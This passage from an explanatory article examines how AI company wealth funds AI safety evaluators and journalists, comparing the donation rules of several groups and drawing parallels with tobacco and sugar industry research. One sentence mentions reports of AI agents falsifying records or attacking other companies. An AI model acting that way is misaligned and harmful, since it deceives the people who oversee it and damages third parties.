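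Moskovitz's public unease is stronger evidence than either statement. When he called for a slowdown on the day of Anthropic's listing, he said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". A person who mainly wanted a higher share price would have kept quiet that day. But a grant would be much stronger evidence than a statement, and he has not said whether the nonprofit that holds the stake will pay for campaigns to slow the companies down.

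Journalists with this kind of funding have also written critically about Anthropic. Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient, published the article that drew attention to Karnofsky's remark and reported Elmore's accusation against its own funder. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars funders from choosing or reviewing stories and requires Transformer to disclose its ties to funders when it reports on them. The article disclosed three such ties. Its critical reporting is evidence against some critics' suspicion that Anthropic's allies are paying for favourable coverage.

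### Donation rules and their gaps

The groups have adopted very different rules about money.

| Who set the rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| METR | No money from AI companies or employees of the leading ones | Free model access, pooled funds, early investors |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Transformer's publisher | No money from leading AI companies or, for now, their employees | Foundations whose donors hold AI shares |
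| Epoch AI | Editorial control over published work, and disclosure of industry sponsors | Fees, and some contracts under $30,000 |
| Anthropic | Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic | Donations from Anthropic's staff |

Other groups had not published any rule on donations from AI company employees when Transformer checked in early 2026. They included the Center for AI Safety, the research group FAR AI and MIRI, an older institute that works on risks from advanced AI.

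Some evaluators reject METR's approach. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as they do in larger, established industries. Regular fees could support many more evaluators than charity can. But the Gujarat experiment showed that paid inspection can fail badly when the inspected company also chooses the inspector. AI companies currently decide which evaluators get access.

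Money that passes through a foundation is the hardest to control. Suppose an Anthropic employee gives $10 million to a pooled fund, and the fund's manager chooses to give METR $2 million. METR bans gifts made "at the direction of" company employees, but the employee didn't direct this grant. If employees of leading AI companies supplied 40% of the pool, about $800,000 of METR's grant came from them. The manager provides some protection, since the employee can't threaten METR over a bad report. But the manager wants the employee to give again next year, and may hesitate to fund work that would annoy the fund's largest donors.

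A donor-advised fund gives less protection because the original donor recommends each grant. METR's wording seems to cover an employee who donates through one, but METR would need to know whose account the money came from. The rule as METR states it would no longer apply to an employee who quit Anthropic, kept the shares and then donated.

Foundations' conflict-of-interest rules mostly cover their staff. Open Philanthropy, for example, barred team members from trading shares in companies on a restricted list. That stops grantmakers from profiting from inside knowledge, but staff holdings matter much less than those of the donors, whose stake in Anthropic is worth billions.

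Evaluators could close much of this gap by asking each fund what share of its money comes from people or institutions with large holdings in the companies they test, and publishing the total. Capping that money would also help. METR once capped gifts from company employees at half its funding, and a lower cap on all money tied to one company's shares would also cover founders, investors and foundations. Small groups might not be able to afford a strict cap, since few AI safety donors lack such shares.

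### Government and industry money as alternatives

Government institutes don't need to please AI donors, and some have legal powers that no charity has. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, expected the EU's AI Office to become in August 2026 the first regulator with binding powers over the most advanced AI. Government money also supports outside groups such as METR, which receives funding from Britain's AI Security Institute and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the AI Office.

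Government funding brings other pressures. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of America's AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff may not depend on Anthropic's money, but they work for the president whom Sacks advises. An evaluator who relied on a government hostile to AI regulation would have as much reason to soften a finding as one who relied on Anthropic's founders. Having both kinds of funder is safer because they are unlikely to want the same findings.

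AI companies can also pool their money. The AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with a little over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists including Tallinn and Schmidt, both early investors in Anthropic. Pooling reduces each company's influence over a grantee, and a researcher funded by four rivals has less reason to flatter one of them. But it does little about the interest all four share in research that lets them keep building. The fund is also much smaller than METR's $71 million.

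Illinois has chosen a third approach, in which the law requires each company to commission its own audits. This guarantees demand for auditors without relying on charity, but it lets companies choose their auditors. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, backed the law. Its founder, Miles Brundage, formerly led policy research at OpenAI. Groups that promote or carry out audits would have an interest in making them compulsory even if none of their money came from AI wealth.

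MINT Research also describes a pilot with Google DeepMind in which Google couldn't see the evaluator's test questions. Such methods stop a company from preparing its model for the test, as OpenAI could in theory have done with most of FrontierMath, but they don't address who pays for the evaluation.

### How far the tobacco comparison carries over

Barnes and Bero's finding that nearly all industry-linked reviewers declared second-hand smoke harmless is a poor guide to what many AI safety grantees will conclude about the dangers of AI. Cigarette makers paid for doubt about whether their product was harmful, whereas many AI safety donors pay people to say that AI could be catastrophic, and Anthropic's own leaders say so too.

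Sacks could reply that talk of catastrophe advertises the product, since only a very powerful technology could threaten the world. That is plausible for claims about what a model can do, but much less so for reports that AI agents falsify records or attack other companies, because such reports would put off most customers.

The evidence from drug research applies best when a company pays for a test of its own product. OpenAI's commission for FrontierMath is one example, and the Illinois audits will be another. In such cases the company, like a drug maker, can influence the questions, the comparison and perhaps the decision to publish. A foundation's general grant to Redwood is different, because the foundation has no model being tested and often won't know what Redwood will study.

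The sugar industry is a closer parallel for philanthropy. It accepted that sugar damaged teeth but paid for remedies that let people keep eating it. Donors with AI shares may likewise accept that AI is dangerous but prefer remedies that let companies keep building it, such as better testing, monitoring and control. They would then neglect research on how governments could halt development and check that nobody was cheating. In that case, both accusations would be partly right, because the field would receive plenty of money to warn about AI but very little to work out how to stop its development.

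This is the likeliest bias in AI safety funding, but the evidence for it is thin, consisting mostly of Elmore's experience, Karnofsky's stated preference and the small budget of one campaign group. People could also favor the same priorities for honest reasons. Dentists knew that eating less sugar worked, whereas nobody knows whether governments could enforce a halt to AI. Even a successful halt would presumably last only until researchers had found a way to control the next models, so the technical work would be needed anyway. Elmore concludes instead that meaningful technical work will come only after a pause.

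Lesser and colleagues argued that scientists' personal biases tend to cancel out across a large field. This gives little reassurance about AI safety, where many researchers share both a worldview and a funder. A researcher could look for the bias by sorting several years of public grants by the remedy they support and comparing funders with and without large AI holdings. There may be too few funders without such holdings for a precise answer.

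Moskovitz's case may be a more telling test. He now says that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, but a nonprofit he funded received a stake that would probably lose value if they did. If Coefficient Giving starts funding serious work on how to slow AI development, conviction will have outweighed the value of the shares. If it still avoids such work several years from now and gives no convincing reason, Elmore's accusation will look considerably stronger.
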